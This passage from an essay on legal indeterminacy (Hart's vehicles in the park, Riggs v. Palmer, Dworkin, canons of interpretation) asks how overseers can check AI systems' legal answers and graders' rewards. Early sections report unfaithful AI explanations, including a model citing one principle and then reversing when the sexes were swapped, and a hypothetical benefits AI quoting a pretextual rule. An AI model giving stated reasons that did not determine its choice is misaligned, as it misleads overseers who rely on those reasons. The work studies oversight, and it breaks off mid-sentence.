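A lawyer might reply that human judges do the same thing. The legal realists, a school of mostly American scholars, thought so. Schauer (2008) describes their view that citations in legal opinions are little more than decoration. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* attributes a related idea to Jerome Frank, Karl Llewellyn and others, that judges first prefer an outcome and then search the precedents to justify it. Even if the realists are right, an appeal court reviews the reasons a judge gave, not how she came to think of them. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) takes a similar position on legal AI. It argues that what matters is which official acts give an answer legal force, and that explaining the model's behavior afterwards is no substitute for identifying those acts.

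This reply works when the overseer can judge the whole argument herself. The 25-year-old who wants to be a senator can read the age limit and compare it with her own age, so it makes no difference whether the model remembered the rule or looked it up. The same is true of a lawyer who reads the sources and checks every step, because she is using the AI for suggestions and can judge them wherever they came from. A tenant who can confirm only that the quoted words exist is trusting the system for everything else, so she has reason to care whether its answer depended on the law.

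The reply fails when the overseer uses the stated reason to predict later decisions. Suppose a benefits agency's AI refuses a claim and quotes the provision on late applications. An official confirms that the claim was late and the refusal was lawful. She then lets the system handle the next thousand claims, expecting it to approve those that arrive on time. If the system actually refused the first claim because of the applicant's irregular work history, it may keep refusing people with similar histories and quote some other provision. Checking the first decision more thoroughly would not have warned her of this.

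Credit applicants face a smaller version of this problem. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the right test of an explanation's faithfulness depends partly on the purpose of the disclosure, using the example of notices in which US lenders explain why they refused credit. An applicant may use the notice to decide what to change before she applies again. If it gives a reason that would have justified the refusal but had no effect on it, she could change the wrong thing.

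A model's stated reasons can help predict its answers in similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from health, business and ethics. Other models tried to predict each model's answer to the second case, with and without seeing its explanation of its first answer. Seeing the explanation removed 11–37% of the prediction errors. Models' own explanations also helped more than those that outside models wrote for the same answers. But 5–15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer, and the rate was 6–9% for the leading commercial models in the test.

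In one of those cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Either choice can be reasonably defended, so an overseer who judged each answer separately could have accepted both. Each reading of a contested provision can also be reasonably defended, and the argument an AI system gives in one case is a poor guide to what it will decide in the next unless that argument actually determined the choice.

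## When does the text of a law fail to settle a case?

Two lawyers can agree on the exact words of a provision, on its legal force and on what happened, and still disagree about who should win. The cause is usually one of these:

- Ambiguity: the words have two distinct meanings. If a tax exemption covers "charities and schools registered before 2020", a charity registered in 2023 will argue that the date applies only to schools.
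- Vagueness: the meaning is familiar but has no sharp edge. Everybody knows what "night" means in a noise ordinance, but nobody can name the minute when it begins.
- Open texture: a word that has caused no trouble becomes uncertain when something new turns up, such as an electric scooter in a park whose rule about vehicles dates from 1950. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea. He thought that this could happen to any word that describes the world.
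- Conflicting provisions: one section of a housing code gives a tenant thirty days to appeal against an order, another gives her fourteen, and her order falls under both.
- Gaps: a statute sets a deadline for answering a notice that arrives by post or by hand, and the notice came by email.
- Evaluative words: a landlord must repair the heating within a "reasonable" time. Lawyers can argue about whether a week in January is reasonable even if they agree on everything that happened that week.

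Doubt can also come from how the facts are described. *Indeterminacy and Good Faith Politics and Legitimacy* points out that the same events can be described more or less generally and over a longer or shorter period. Suppose an employer fires a worker the day after she complains about safety. Anyone who looks only at that week will suspect retaliation, but someone who looks at the whole year, in which she received four written warnings, may not.

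A careful drafter can remove an ambiguity or a conflict between two sections. Vagueness and open texture are harder to remove, because the words used in a definition are also unclear in some cases. Much of the philosophical debate about this concerns one imaginary rule for a public park.

### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a law that forbids taking a vehicle into the park. The law plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes. He argued that a general word such as "vehicle" must have a core of settled meaning, or nobody could use it to communicate. Around this core is a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case but lack others. A judge cannot tell from the word alone which features count.

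Hart concluded that judges cannot decide cases in the penumbra by deduction. A deduction would start from a rule ("no vehicles") and a classification ("this is a vehicle") and end in a verdict. The verdict follows logically once somebody has made the classification, but logic does not help them make it. Hart cited *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), about a man who took a stolen airplane across state lines. The statute made it a crime to do this with a stolen vehicle. The Supreme Court decided that an airplane was not a vehicle for this purpose, a decision that no dictionary definition could have required.

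A judge may choose what a word in a law means without noticing. Hart describes a judge applying a ban on vehicles who thinks of an ordinary car, picks out three of its features (it normally travels on land, it can carry a person, and it can propel itself) and treats them as the definition of a vehicle. This judge has to ban an electric toy car and allow bicycles. His reasoning looks strictly logical, but the result comes from the features he chose, and he chose them without asking what the rule was for. An AI system could quote the rule exactly and then make the same argument.

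Hart thought that judges should decide penumbral cases in light of social aims, and that such decisions could be rational without being deductions. He also warned American lawyers against becoming preoccupied with the penumbra. He argued that it would make no sense to speak of rules controlling courts' decisions unless those rules had a settled core.

Lon Fuller thought that Hart was wrong about the core. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined local patriots who want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other residents think it an eyesore and cite the rule against vehicles. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is far from clear that the rule forbids the memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, observes that Fuller would probably have largely agreed with Hart about the penumbra. The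 truck example is a more serious challenge because it puts in doubt whether language alone can fix a core.

Fuller argues that a case is easy when the reader can see roughly what the rule is for. A ban on vehicles in a park excludes a noisy car whether the ban is meant to preserve quiet or protect pedestrians. Nobody has to choose between those aims, so the rule appears to need no interpretation.

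Fuller's other example is a statute that makes sleeping in a railway station punishable by a five-dollar fine. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who has fallen asleep sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a late train. The other has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but has not yet fallen asleep. The words of the statute cover the passenger but not the man with the blanket. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the second man and released the first would have been unfaithful to the law, and he clearly thinks not.

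Fuller is more convincing about the passenger than about the man with the blanket. Hart mentions fairness as one reason to give the words of a criminal statute the meaning an ordinary person would think of first. Someone who reads that sleeping is an offense would not expect a fine for lying awake.

The passenger's case is hard for an overseer to check. Suppose an AI system concludes that he must pay the fine, quotes the words "to sleep in any railway station" and adds that he was asleep. The answer passes the quotation check, and it would pass a support check if the checker read the words literally. If Fuller is right, the answer is still bad, and the overseer can discover this only by asking why the legislature passed the statute.

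### The grandson who poisoned his grandfather

In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), the New York Court of Appeals faced a conflict between the words of the law and its purpose. Francis Palmer had made a will leaving small sums to his two daughters and most of his property to his grandson Elmer. In 1882 Elmer, who was sixteen and knew his grandfather might change the will, poisoned him. Elmer was serving a sentence for second-degree murder when the daughters sued to stop him from inheriting.

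Judge Earl, who wrote for the majority, conceded that the statutes on wills gave Elmer the property "if literally construed". He gave two main reasons for refusing to read them literally. The first was that the legislators wanted people to receive what a will left them, but could never have wanted this for someone who had killed to get it. Earl cited a similar case from Bologna, where a law that severely punished anyone who drew blood in the streets did not apply to a barber who opened a patient's vein there. The second reason was that general maxims of the common law limit the operation of every statute, and one of them is that nobody may profit from his own crime.

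Judge Gray dissented, and one colleague joined him. He wrote that he would readily have agreed with the aunts if conscience could decide the case. But the legislature had set out exactly how a person could revoke a will, and a murder by the beneficiary was not one of the ways. Taking the property from Elmer would also add to his punishment, which Gray thought a court had no power to do.

French law barred killers from inheriting from their victims, but New York had no such provision. Earl inferred that New York's legislators knew of the French rule and considered the common-law maxims sufficient. Gray drew the opposite conclusion, that the courts could not create the rule without legislation.

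In his dissent, Gray quoted the section on revoking wills. Earl's reading of the statutes prevailed, although he never quoted them. An overseer who demanded the exact words of the governing statute would have found Gray's dissent easier to check. A requirement that allowed case law would have suited Earl better, because he quoted a Supreme Court decision that denied life insurance money to a man who had murdered the person insured.

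The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made *Riggs* famous among legal theorists. In "The Model of Rules" (1967), he called the maxim about profiting from one's own wrong a principle rather than a rule. A rule either applies to a case or does not, while a principle can be outweighed by other considerations. The law sometimes lets people profit from a wrong. For example, someone who trespasses across a neighbor's land for long enough may gain a right to cross it. Hart held that when the settled rules don't decide a case, the judge has to make a choice that the law does not dictate. Dworkin replied that principles are part of the law too, so the judge still has a legal duty to weigh them and reach the answer they support.

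Dworkin concluded that nearly every hard case has a right answer. To find it, a judge asks which principles fit the existing statutes and precedents. If several fit, she chooses the one that gives the best moral justification for that body of law as a whole. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he applied this method to an English case about a mother who suffered psychological injury after seeing her badly hurt family in the hospital. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) cites it as a case with several plausible resolutions, all consistent with precedent. Dworkin did not consider them equally correct, because he thought the moral comparison would show one to be better.

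Critics object that judges disagree about morality as well. Dworkin expected that disagreement, and he held that a legal claim can be true even if some competent people could never be persuaded of it. He may be right, but the overseer would still have no test that both sides would accept.

Caputo sees a similar problem in AI. A model's training data, like a judge's precedents, may fit more than one answer to a new question, so developers try to instill principles to guide the choice. Readers cannot identify those principles from a quotation of the statute.

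### How far does the doubt extend?

The legal realists doubted that the sources of law usually justify only one decision on appeal. *How to Cabin the Realist Indeterminacy Thesis* (Leiter, 2024) reconstructs their central argument, which holds that the legal profession accepts several ways of interpreting the same source and that these can lead to opposite results. A lawyer may read a precedent narrowly or broadly, and Karl Llewellyn listed canons of interpretation in opposing pairs. In this argument, a method is legitimate simply because lawyers and judges accept it. Leiter thinks the resulting indeterminacy is mostly limited to cases that reach the appeal courts.

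Critical Legal Studies, a movement of left-wing legal scholars that became prominent in the 1980s, often went further. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Indeterminacy* (2004) describes the strongest version of the claim, that a lawyer can justify any result in any dispute as legally correct.

*On the Indeterminacy Crisis* (Solum, 1987) describes one technique these scholars used, which was to find a counterrule for every rule. Duncan Kennedy took an example from contract law. If one party to a contract agrees to do more and gets nothing new in return, a court will not enforce the agreement. But the court may enforce it if the judge finds that the parties had canceled the old contract and made a new one. The two rules cover almost the same situations, so a skillful judge can reach either result. According to *Nine Takes on Indeterminacy, With Special Emphasis on the Criminal Law*, Mark Kelman made such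 arguments for both sides of criminal cases he had not specially selected, and suggested that even the easy cases were indeterminate.

Gary Peller suggested that the constitutional minimum age of thirty-five for presidents might stand for a level of maturity that people now reach at a different age. The same argument would reopen the question of whether a 25-year-old can be a senator.

Solum answers that a judge who cares what the drafters meant would need startling new evidence about eighteenth-century English before reading "thirty-five" as "mature". He adds that even if the clause did refer to maturity, the rule would be looser than it looks but would still exclude a very immature eleven-year-old.

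He makes the point precise by distinguishing the set of all results a judge could imaginably order, however absurd, from the set of results she could square with the legal materials as a whole.

- The law is determinate for a case if the set of legally acceptable results has exactly one member.
- It is indeterminate if every imaginable result is legally acceptable.
- It is underdeterminate if the law excludes some imaginable results but leaves more than one.

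For Solum, a case is hard if the acceptable results include a win for each side, so a case can be hard without being indeterminate. He thinks the law is underdeterminate in many actual cases, if only about details such as the size of a traffic fine. But he calls it "pure nonsense" to describe the law as completely indeterminate in any of them, because even in the hardest case the court will give judgment for one of the parties and not for a stranger. Other cases are completely determinate. Solum's example is that the first paragraph of his article does not slander the novelist Gore Vidal.

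Some scholars still defend the strongest claim. In *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules*, Pi argues that neither examples nor words can fix a legal rule, so neither precedents nor statutes can limit the legally correct outcomes. Solum had already answered an earlier argument of this type. It is logically possible to read "motor vehicle" in a traffic code as excluding blue Mercedes cars on Tuesdays, and to read any definition of the term just as perversely. But no court would accept that reading, and drivers of blue Mercedes cars stop at red lights on Tuesdays. Pi attributes regularities like this to causes outside the law, such as social conditioning. An overseer does not have to settle what causes them, since she only needs to know which readings competent lawyers accept.

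Leiter (1995), in *Legal Indeterminacy*, objects that Solum greatly overstates the importance of the difference between indeterminate and underdeterminate law. People worry about indeterminacy because they want judges to have legal grounds for choosing one outcome over another. If the law justifies two outcomes, it gives judges no grounds for choosing between them, however many absurd results it excludes. Leiter also argues that examples like the Gore Vidal paragraph reveal very little about how clear the law is when people do sue, because nobody would sue over them.

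Critical scholars had argued that partial indeterminacy makes the law illegitimate. According to *Legal Hermeneutics* (Leyh, 1992), Ken Kress, another moderate, surveyed the main theories of why law is legitimate and then cautiously questioned whether indeterminacy matters to them.

Leiter's objection is strong when the question is whether a tenant must leave her home, because only yes and no matter to her. If the law permits both, ruling out other answers does not help her. But Solum's distinction is still useful for checking AI systems, which sometimes give answers that no competent lawyer would defend. An overseer can reject those answers even without being able to choose between the rest.

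### What people mean by "no right answer"

People who say a hard case has no right answer may be making any of three claims, and an overseer's job depends on which is true.

They may mean that the law favors no answer over any other. If so, an overseer could never reject an AI system's conclusion on legal grounds, because any conclusion could come with a genuine quotation and a competent argument. She could still ask what a court would probably do. Leiter distinguishes what legal reasons justify from what causes judges to decide as they do. If a judge nearly always sides with landlords, lawyers can predict her rulings even where the statute would justify either result. An AI system trained on her past decisions could do the same, and attach a quotation to each prediction.

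A more modest claim is that the law permits several answers and excludes the rest. The electric scooter is probably such a case. The overseer should accept either answer about whether the rider may enter the park, if it is competently argued. But she should object to any claim that the quoted rule requires the system's answer, because the rule supports the opposite answer equally well. She should also reject an answer that sends the rider to prison if the only penalty is a fine.

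Dworkin holds that one answer is right, even though competent people cannot agree on which. Leiter draws on a distinction that Kress had discussed in a later article. The law is metaphysically determinate if a right answer exists, and epistemologically determinate if people can be justified in saying which answer it is. If Dworkin was right about *Riggs*, Gray missed the right answer, but further reading of the statute would not have proved that to him. On this view the overseer cannot accept both answers, so she has to compare the arguments. She might ask whether each one deals with the precedents against it, and whether its principle would produce absurd results elsewhere. She needs legal training for this, or help from someone who has it.

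When two competent lawyers quote the same words and reach opposite conclusions, the overseer often cannot tell whether the law permits both answers or only one is right. Judges disagree about this too. *Constitutional Interpretation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the divisions on today's Supreme Court are really disputes about how determinate legal texts are, so one justice may think the text settles a question that a colleague considers open.

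The simplest way to score an AI system's legal answers is to compare them with what the court decided. In *Riggs*, the two lower courts ruled for Elmer before the New York Court of Appeals reversed them. This method would have marked "Elmer inherits" correct before the reversal and wrong after it, even though the wording of the will and the arguments on each side stayed the same.

Matching the court is a sensible standard for a user who wants to know the current law in New York, because *Riggs* answered the question there. It is a poor measure of legal reasoning, since it would give Gray's dissent a score of zero. A scorer could instead accept every answer the law permits, but experts would first have to agree on which answers those are. The scorer could also grade the argument and ignore the conclusion, as law professors often do, so that a student who argues well for Elmer can score as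 high as one who argues well against him. This is probably the fairest method for contested provisions, but also the slowest and the hardest to automate.

### How much law is contested?

Most applications of law never lead to a dispute. Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, said in lectures at Yale in 1921 that most people follow the law all their lives without needing a court to tell them what it requires. When they do go to court, he added, they argue more often about the facts than about the law.

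Published judgments give a different impression because they come from an unusual sample of disputes. If both sides expect the same result, they can usually save money by settling. A party who loses at trial has little reason to pay for a hopeless appeal. The Supreme Court then picks only a few of the remaining cases. Solum notes that it looks for legal uncertainty, and it usually declines cases where the existing rules give a clear result. Even so, in recent years the justices have decided roughly four in ten argued cases unanimously.

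George Priest and Benjamin Klein developed the modern theory of this selection in 1984. Leiter explains that their theory concerns whether the parties can predict the outcome, which is not quite the same as whether the law is clear. Parties may go to trial over a clear rule because they cannot tell whether the jury will be prejudiced, and they may settle a case in which the law is unclear because everyone knows how the judge will vote. Solum adds that some defendants fight claims the plaintiffs are certain to win, in order to delay payment. So a lawsuit is only weak evidence that the law was contested.

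The absence of a lawsuit is weak evidence too. In one large American study, people made claims for 44% of injuries from motor accidents, 7% of injuries at work and 3% of other injuries. Some of those who made no claim must have had uncertain cases that were not worth the expense.

Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for the share of legal questions that are contested. Solum thinks careful study of the cases could show how much flexibility judges have. But scholars would still disagree about what to count, because the clearest applications of law never become cases.

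How often an overseer encounters contested provisions depends mainly on what people ask the system. They will come up only occasionally in questions about filing deadlines, but all the time in a tool for drafting appeals. Tests of AI systems also vary in how many contested provisions they include. Multiple-choice bar questions, like those in Liao's audit, are supposed to have one correct answer each, so they include too few to represent an appeal lawyer's work. A test built from Supreme Court decisions would include far too many to represent a tenant's questions about her lease.

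## Which step does a quotation leave unsupported?

Suppose a charity that registered in 2023 asks two AI systems whether the tax exemption for "charities and schools registered before 2020" applies to it. Both quote the exemption exactly and get the registration date right, but one answers that the charity is exempt and the other that it must pay.

### Four parts of a legal argument

Each answer has four parts: the text (T), the interpretive premise (I), the facts (F) and the conclusion (C). The interpretive premise is the statement that the quoted words, in this context, mean one particular rule.

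| Part | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| T | "charities and schools registered before 2020" | the same |
| I | The date limits only schools, so every charity is exempt | The date limits both, so a charity is exempt only if it registered before 2020 |
| F | The applicant is a charity that registered in 2023 | the same |
| C | It is exempt | It must pay |

With I in place, each conclusion follows by simple deduction, which a program could check if somebody first wrote the rule as code. Without I, neither conclusion follows, because adding a premise to a valid deduction never makes it invalid. If T and F alone proved that the charity is exempt, they would still prove it after someone added the second reading. But T, F and the second reading together prove that the charity must pay, so the second reading would have to contradict the statute or the facts, and it contradicts neither.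 The same argument with the first reading shows that T and F alone don't prove that the charity must pay.

A writer can hide the disputed step among the facts. An answer about Hart's park might list "the electric scooter is a vehicle" next to the scooter's weight and top speed. That classification depends on what "vehicle" means in this rule, so it belongs in I.

### Warrants and premises

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described a similar gap in 1958. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) explains his standard example, the claim that a man named Harry is a British subject. Its datum is that Harry was born in Bermuda. If someone asks how his birthplace supports the claim, the answer is a warrant, a general rule that connects this kind of datum to this kind of claim. Here, the warrant is that birth in Bermuda normally makes someone a British subject. If they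 ask why they should accept the warrant, the answer is its backing, here the nationality statutes.

Toulmin treated the statute as backing, not as data. He held that an argument from datum and warrant can be put in a formally valid form, while an argument from datum and backing normally cannot. An overseer who receives the facts and a pinpoint quotation has the datum and the backing, but she still needs the warrant, which is the particular rule that the words are supposed to mean. Toulmin had no separate name for I, the claim that this backing supports this warrant and not a rival one. He did not specify which statutes he meant, since nobody in his example was arguing about their wording.

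The Polish theorist Jerzy Wróblewski called a decision internally justified if it follows from the premises the judge chose, and externally justified if those premises are justified. Both answers about the charity are internally justified once they state I. According to Rodríguez's *Legal Adjudication, Material Corecctness, and Moral Objectivity* (2024), Robert Alexy and several others hold that easy cases need only internal justification, while hard cases also need external justification. Rodríguez thinks this confuses a valid argument with a sound one. A valid argument can start from a false premise, so a judge who wants a correct result needs correct premises in every case.

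This seems right, and it applies to the 25-year-old who wants to be a senator. Her answer also depends on an interpretive premise, that "Thirty Years" means thirty years since birth, but nobody would ask her to defend it. The charity's question needs the same kind of premise, and people do ask for a defense of that one.

Neil MacCormick, a Scottish legal philosopher, considered how to make that defense. When either of two rulings would support a valid deduction, a judge has to choose between them, and he called this the problem of second-order justification. He thought the judge should ask whether each ruling is consistent with existing law and fits its wider principles, and what would happen if courts applied it to every similar case. A lawyer for the tax authority might argue that legislators who closed the exemption to new schools had no reason to leave it open to new charities. The charity's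 lawyer might reply that the legislature wanted people to keep founding charities. Both arguments are about I, and neither appears in the quoted phrase.

### What "supported" can mean

A support check should expose a missing premise, but it usually gives only one of two labels, supported or unsupported. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) argue in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* that "supported" covers very different steps. They asked four commercial AI systems for the quarterly revenue of an invented company, Acme, whose report gave total revenue of $847.2 million. All the answers were plausibly supported, but one system repeated the figure, another rounded it, and a third assumed that "revenue" in the question meant "total revenue" in the report, which the user might not have intended.

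If the user asks whether Acme is doing well, no single sentence can settle it, because the system has to apply criteria that are not in the report. It might count revenue growth, perhaps, or the report's own phrases about strong performance. The answer can still cite a real sentence and receive the same label as the copied revenue figure. In law, too, the answer about the senator's age and either answer about the charity could all be labeled "supported".

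Sarkar and colleagues want interfaces to show readers which kind of support they are looking at, such as a direct quotation, a paraphrase, a deduction, or an inference that holds only under extra assumptions. They suggest Toulmin's scheme as one starting point, but have not yet built or tested the labels. They also note that almost any inference can be described as needing an unstated premise, a difficulty that would be acute in law. Even concluding that an animal sat on the mat because a cat did requires the premise that cats are animals. A warning that an answer depends on an assumption would therefore appear on the senator's answer as well as the charity's. To be useful, the label would have to single out assumptions that competent people reject.

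### Can the premise be quoted too?

The overseer could also demand a source for I, and sometimes the statute provides one. Many statutes have a definitions section, and if this one said that the date applies to charities as well as schools, the AI system could quote that too.

When a law's meaning is contested, lawyers often turn to canons of interpretation, the conventional guidelines for reading legal texts. Mendelson's *Change, Creation, and Unpredictability in Statutory Interpretation* found that most US Supreme Court opinions interpreting statutes in Chief Justice John Roberts's first decade applied at least one canon. Judges created the canons, so they are not in the statute, but an AI system can quote them from judgments and treatises.

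Canons of interpretation come in opposing versions. Llewellyn (1950), in *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision*, lists 28 pairs, each with a "thrust" and a "parry", and cites authorities for both sides. The table paraphrases three of his pairs and adds a case in which each would matter.

| Thrust | Parry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting words apply to the item just before them | Not when the evident sense requires another reading | Whether "registered before 2020" limits charities |
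| Mentioning one thing excludes others | The things mentioned may only be examples | A deadline for answering notices sent "by post or by hand", when the notice came by email |
| Every word must have some effect | A court may disregard words that got in by mistake or conflict with the rest | A landlord who must return a deposit "promptly and within thirty days" pays on day 29 |

Both answers about the charity can now quote a genuine canon as well as the statute, yet they still conflict. Llewellyn drew the same conclusion about advocates, writing that a proposed reading has to "be sold, essentially, by means other than the use of the canon", chiefly by showing that it makes good sense of the situation and that the words can bear that meaning.

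Antonin Scalia, the Supreme Court justice best known for insisting on the text of statutes, answered Llewellyn in a 1995 lecture, *Common-Law Courts in a Civil-Law System*. He dismissed some of the parries as "faux canons" that no careful judge would accept. He said he had never heard of one of them, which lets courts look behind a statute's stated purpose for its real one. He argued that most of the others show only that a canon has exceptions. In his view, each canon is "one indication of meaning", which gives way if stronger indications point elsewhere. *A Dozen Canons of Statutory and Constitutional Text Construction*, a list of principles he published with Garner, also states that no canon is absolute.

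Sinclair (2006), in *Only a Sith Thinks Like That*, complained that scholars had praised Llewellyn's list for decades without checking it, and went through the first seven pairs and their cited cases. He expected much of the conflict to disappear once a reader knew when and why each canon properly applies. On his account, a canon summarizes reasoning that judges have used often enough to give it a fixed wording, so a judge should not use the canon in a case where the reasons behind it are absent.

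These are good replies to anyone who thinks that canons are worthless, but they are much less useful to an overseer who is checking quotations. If a canon is one indication among several, someone has to weigh it against the others, and if it applies only under certain conditions, someone has to show that those conditions hold. Llewellyn and his critics largely agree that quoting the canon does neither.

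Krishnakumar (2016), in *Dueling Canons*, studied cases in which the Supreme Court's majority and dissent relied on the same interpretive tool but drew opposite results from it. The justices often clashed in this way over the meaning of the statutory text. They did so far less often, and at similarly low rates, over the statute's purpose, the legislative record, dictionaries, and canons about language. Because the Court was divided in all of these cases, they cannot show how often canons apply without such conflict in other cases.

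Judges can also treat a canon as more decisive than it is. In *Late-Stage Textualism*, Doerfler (2021) describes how scholars sympathetic to Scalia's approach defended the canons by recasting them as loose generalizations about how people use words, with many exceptions. He accuses the Court of again applying them rigidly, and his main example is *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). That case raised the same kind of doubt as the charity's. An automatic dialing statute covered equipment that could "store or produce" telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and the parties disagreed about whether the final phrase limited both verbs or only "produce". The Court held that it limited both. Justice Alito agreed with the result but warned against applying canons mechanically.

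### The regress of interpretations

Suppose the AI system finds a commentary that explains what the exemption means. That explanation is also made of words, so a lawyer who dislikes it can interpret them differently. She can do the same with any explanation of that explanation.

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a general version of this problem in section 201 of *Philosophical Investigations* (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*). He described the paradox that no rule could determine what to do, because any action can be made to agree with the rule. For example, an ingenious person could interpret "add two each time" so that the right number after 1,000 is 1,004. Saul Kripke took this paradox to be the central problem of the book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes his reading as a "sceptical challenge"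 to the idea that there are facts about what words mean. Some legal scholars, including Mark Tushnet and Charles Yablon, used such arguments to claim that the law is radically indeterminate.

Critics such as Andrei Marmor answer that these scholars misread Wittgenstein, who says later in the same section that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. On the critics' view, he was showing that following a rule cannot always mean interpreting it first. People who have learned a practice simply stop at red lights or write 1,002 after 1,000.

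The critics have the better reading of Wittgenstein, and it explains why easy cases are easy. Lawyers share a way of applying "Thirty Years", so they don't need an explanation of it, and the regress of explanations never starts. But competent lawyers have no shared way of applying a contested provision to the case that divides them, so another explanation is one more text they can disagree about.

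### When a precedent fixes the meaning

A court can settle the disagreement by authority. Suppose the state's highest court has held that the date in this exemption applies to charities as well as schools. The state's trial courts must accept this reading even if they think the other is better. The AI system can then quote the statute for T and the holding for I, and it follows that a charity registered in 2023 must pay. Once the overseer has confirmed that the holding is still binding, she can rely on I without defending it herself. This may be all she needs for a routine question in a settled area of law.

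Quoting an earlier holding is not enough when the new case raises a doubt that the earlier court did not face. For example, a charity might have first registered in 2015, then changed its legal form and registered again in 2023. The holding establishes that the registration date matters for charities, but not which registration counts, so applying it to this charity requires a further interpretive premise.

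The parties may also disagree about how much the earlier case decided. If it concerned a charity that ran a school, the new charity's lawyer will try to confine it to charities of that kind. Llewellyn thought accepted doctrine allowed this, and also allowed a later court to extend the earlier rule to different facts. He once counted 26 ways a respected state court had handled its precedents in a single day's opinions, and he considered all of them correct. In Krishnakumar's study, precedent led the justices to draw opposite conclusions from the same source more often than most canons did. The Supreme Court, unlike a trial court, can overrule Supreme Court precedents, so quoting one need not end the argument there.

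Llewellyn estimated that in about six appeals out of ten, the court has such a clear sense of the situation that the authorities seem to support one result almost without effort. A precedent quoted in one of those opinions will look decisive. On his account, though, the judges have already chosen how to read it based on their view of what makes sense, and the quotation does not show that view.

### What a training reward does with the premise

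The same gap affects any developer who uses quotations to train a legal AI system. Group relative policy optimization, for example, favors answers that score above their group's average. Suppose a model writes eight answers about the charity. It quotes the exemption exactly in all eight, but concludes in five that the charity is exempt and in three that it must pay. Each answer earns 1 point for its genuine quotation. Some graders add another point if they judge that the quotation supports the conclusion.

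| Grader | Each "exempt" answer | Each "must pay" answer | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only the quotation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores support, and reads the date as limiting only schools | 2 | 1 | 1.625 |
| Scores support, and reads the date as limiting both | 1 | 2 | 1.375 |

Under the quotation check, every answer scores the average, so the model learns nothing from this question about which conclusion to prefer. Scoring support does create a preference, but its direction depends entirely on how the grader reads the date. Under one reading, the "exempt" answers score 0.375 above the average and the others 0.625 below it. Under the other reading, the signs are reversed. The grader has to choose an interpretation to score the answers, and a developer who sees only the scores may never learn which one it chose. If Dworkin is right, one of the two readings is mistaken, but the developer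 can't tell which from the scores.

Using several graders does not solve this. If three of five read the date as limiting only schools and the developer averages their verdicts, an "exempt" answer scores 1.6 and a "must pay" answer 1.4. The standard form of the method then divides each answer's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which removes the effect of the gap's size. The "exempt" answers end up about 0.77 standard deviations above the average, exactly as they would if all five graders had agreed, so the trained model would show no trace of the two who dissented.

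The grader could make the scores equal again by giving the support point to both conclusions, but would first have to decide that the law permits both readings.

Models used as graders read the same rule differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studied this in constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic in which a model judges answers against written principles and those judgments become the training signal. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's list. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that required answers to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more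 than 85% of conversations.

These numbers would probably be lower for statutes. Several of the rules are far vaguer than most legislation, and one model out of five differing from the rest was enough to count as disagreement. The models are also old and fairly small by current standards.

Another test by He and colleagues bears more directly on the interpretive premise, I. They told each model to read the rules either broadly, for their purpose, or narrowly, by their wording. Where the two instructions produced opposite verdicts, they checked what the model had decided in the same conversation with no instruction. All five models leaned toward the broad reading on average, although for a few rules most of them favored the narrow one. So a grader given no interpretive premise tends to supply one, and it may supply a different kind for different rules.

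For the five rules that caused the most disagreement, the researchers also gave all the models the same interpretive instruction, drawn from twelve based on legal methods and canons. Disagreement was usually highest, or close to it, without an instruction, but the benefit varied by rule. Many of the twelve reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, while only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. This kind of agreement makes the grading more consistent but not more correct. If a developer told five graders to read the tax exemption narrowly, they might all favor the same conclusion about the charity, but they might favor the opposite one just as consistently if told to read it broadly.

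## How have judges drawn opposite rules from the same words?

Judges who disagree in public have to explain themselves, so a divided judgment usually states the interpretive premises that a quotation alone leaves out. In each of the six cases below, judges reached opposite conclusions from the same words. They disagreed about a different kind of step in the reasoning each time.

### A list joined by "and"

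US federal law sets minimum prison terms for many drug crimes. Lawyers call one provision, 18 U.S.C. § 3553(f), the "safety valve", because it lets a judge ignore the minimum if the defendant meets five criteria. The first criterion concerns his criminal record. Since Congress relaxed it in 2018, a defendant meets it if he "does not have":

- (A) "more than 4 criminal history points", ignoring points from one-point offenses;
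- (B) "a prior 3-point offense"; and
- (C) "a prior 2-point violent offense".

The federal sentencing guidelines assign the points mainly by the length of the sentence for each past offense. A sentence of less than 60 days usually adds one point, 60 days to 13 months adds two, and anything longer adds three.

Mark Pulsifer pleaded guilty in 2020 to distributing at least 50 grams of methamphetamine and faced a minimum sentence of 15 years. Two earlier three-point offenses gave him six points, so he had A and B. He did not have C because he had no two-point violent offense. In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether he met the criterion.

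The government read the list as three separate conditions, so that having any one of the items disqualifies a defendant. Pulsifer argued that only the combination of all three does. If ¬ stands for "not" and ∧ for "and", the two readings are:

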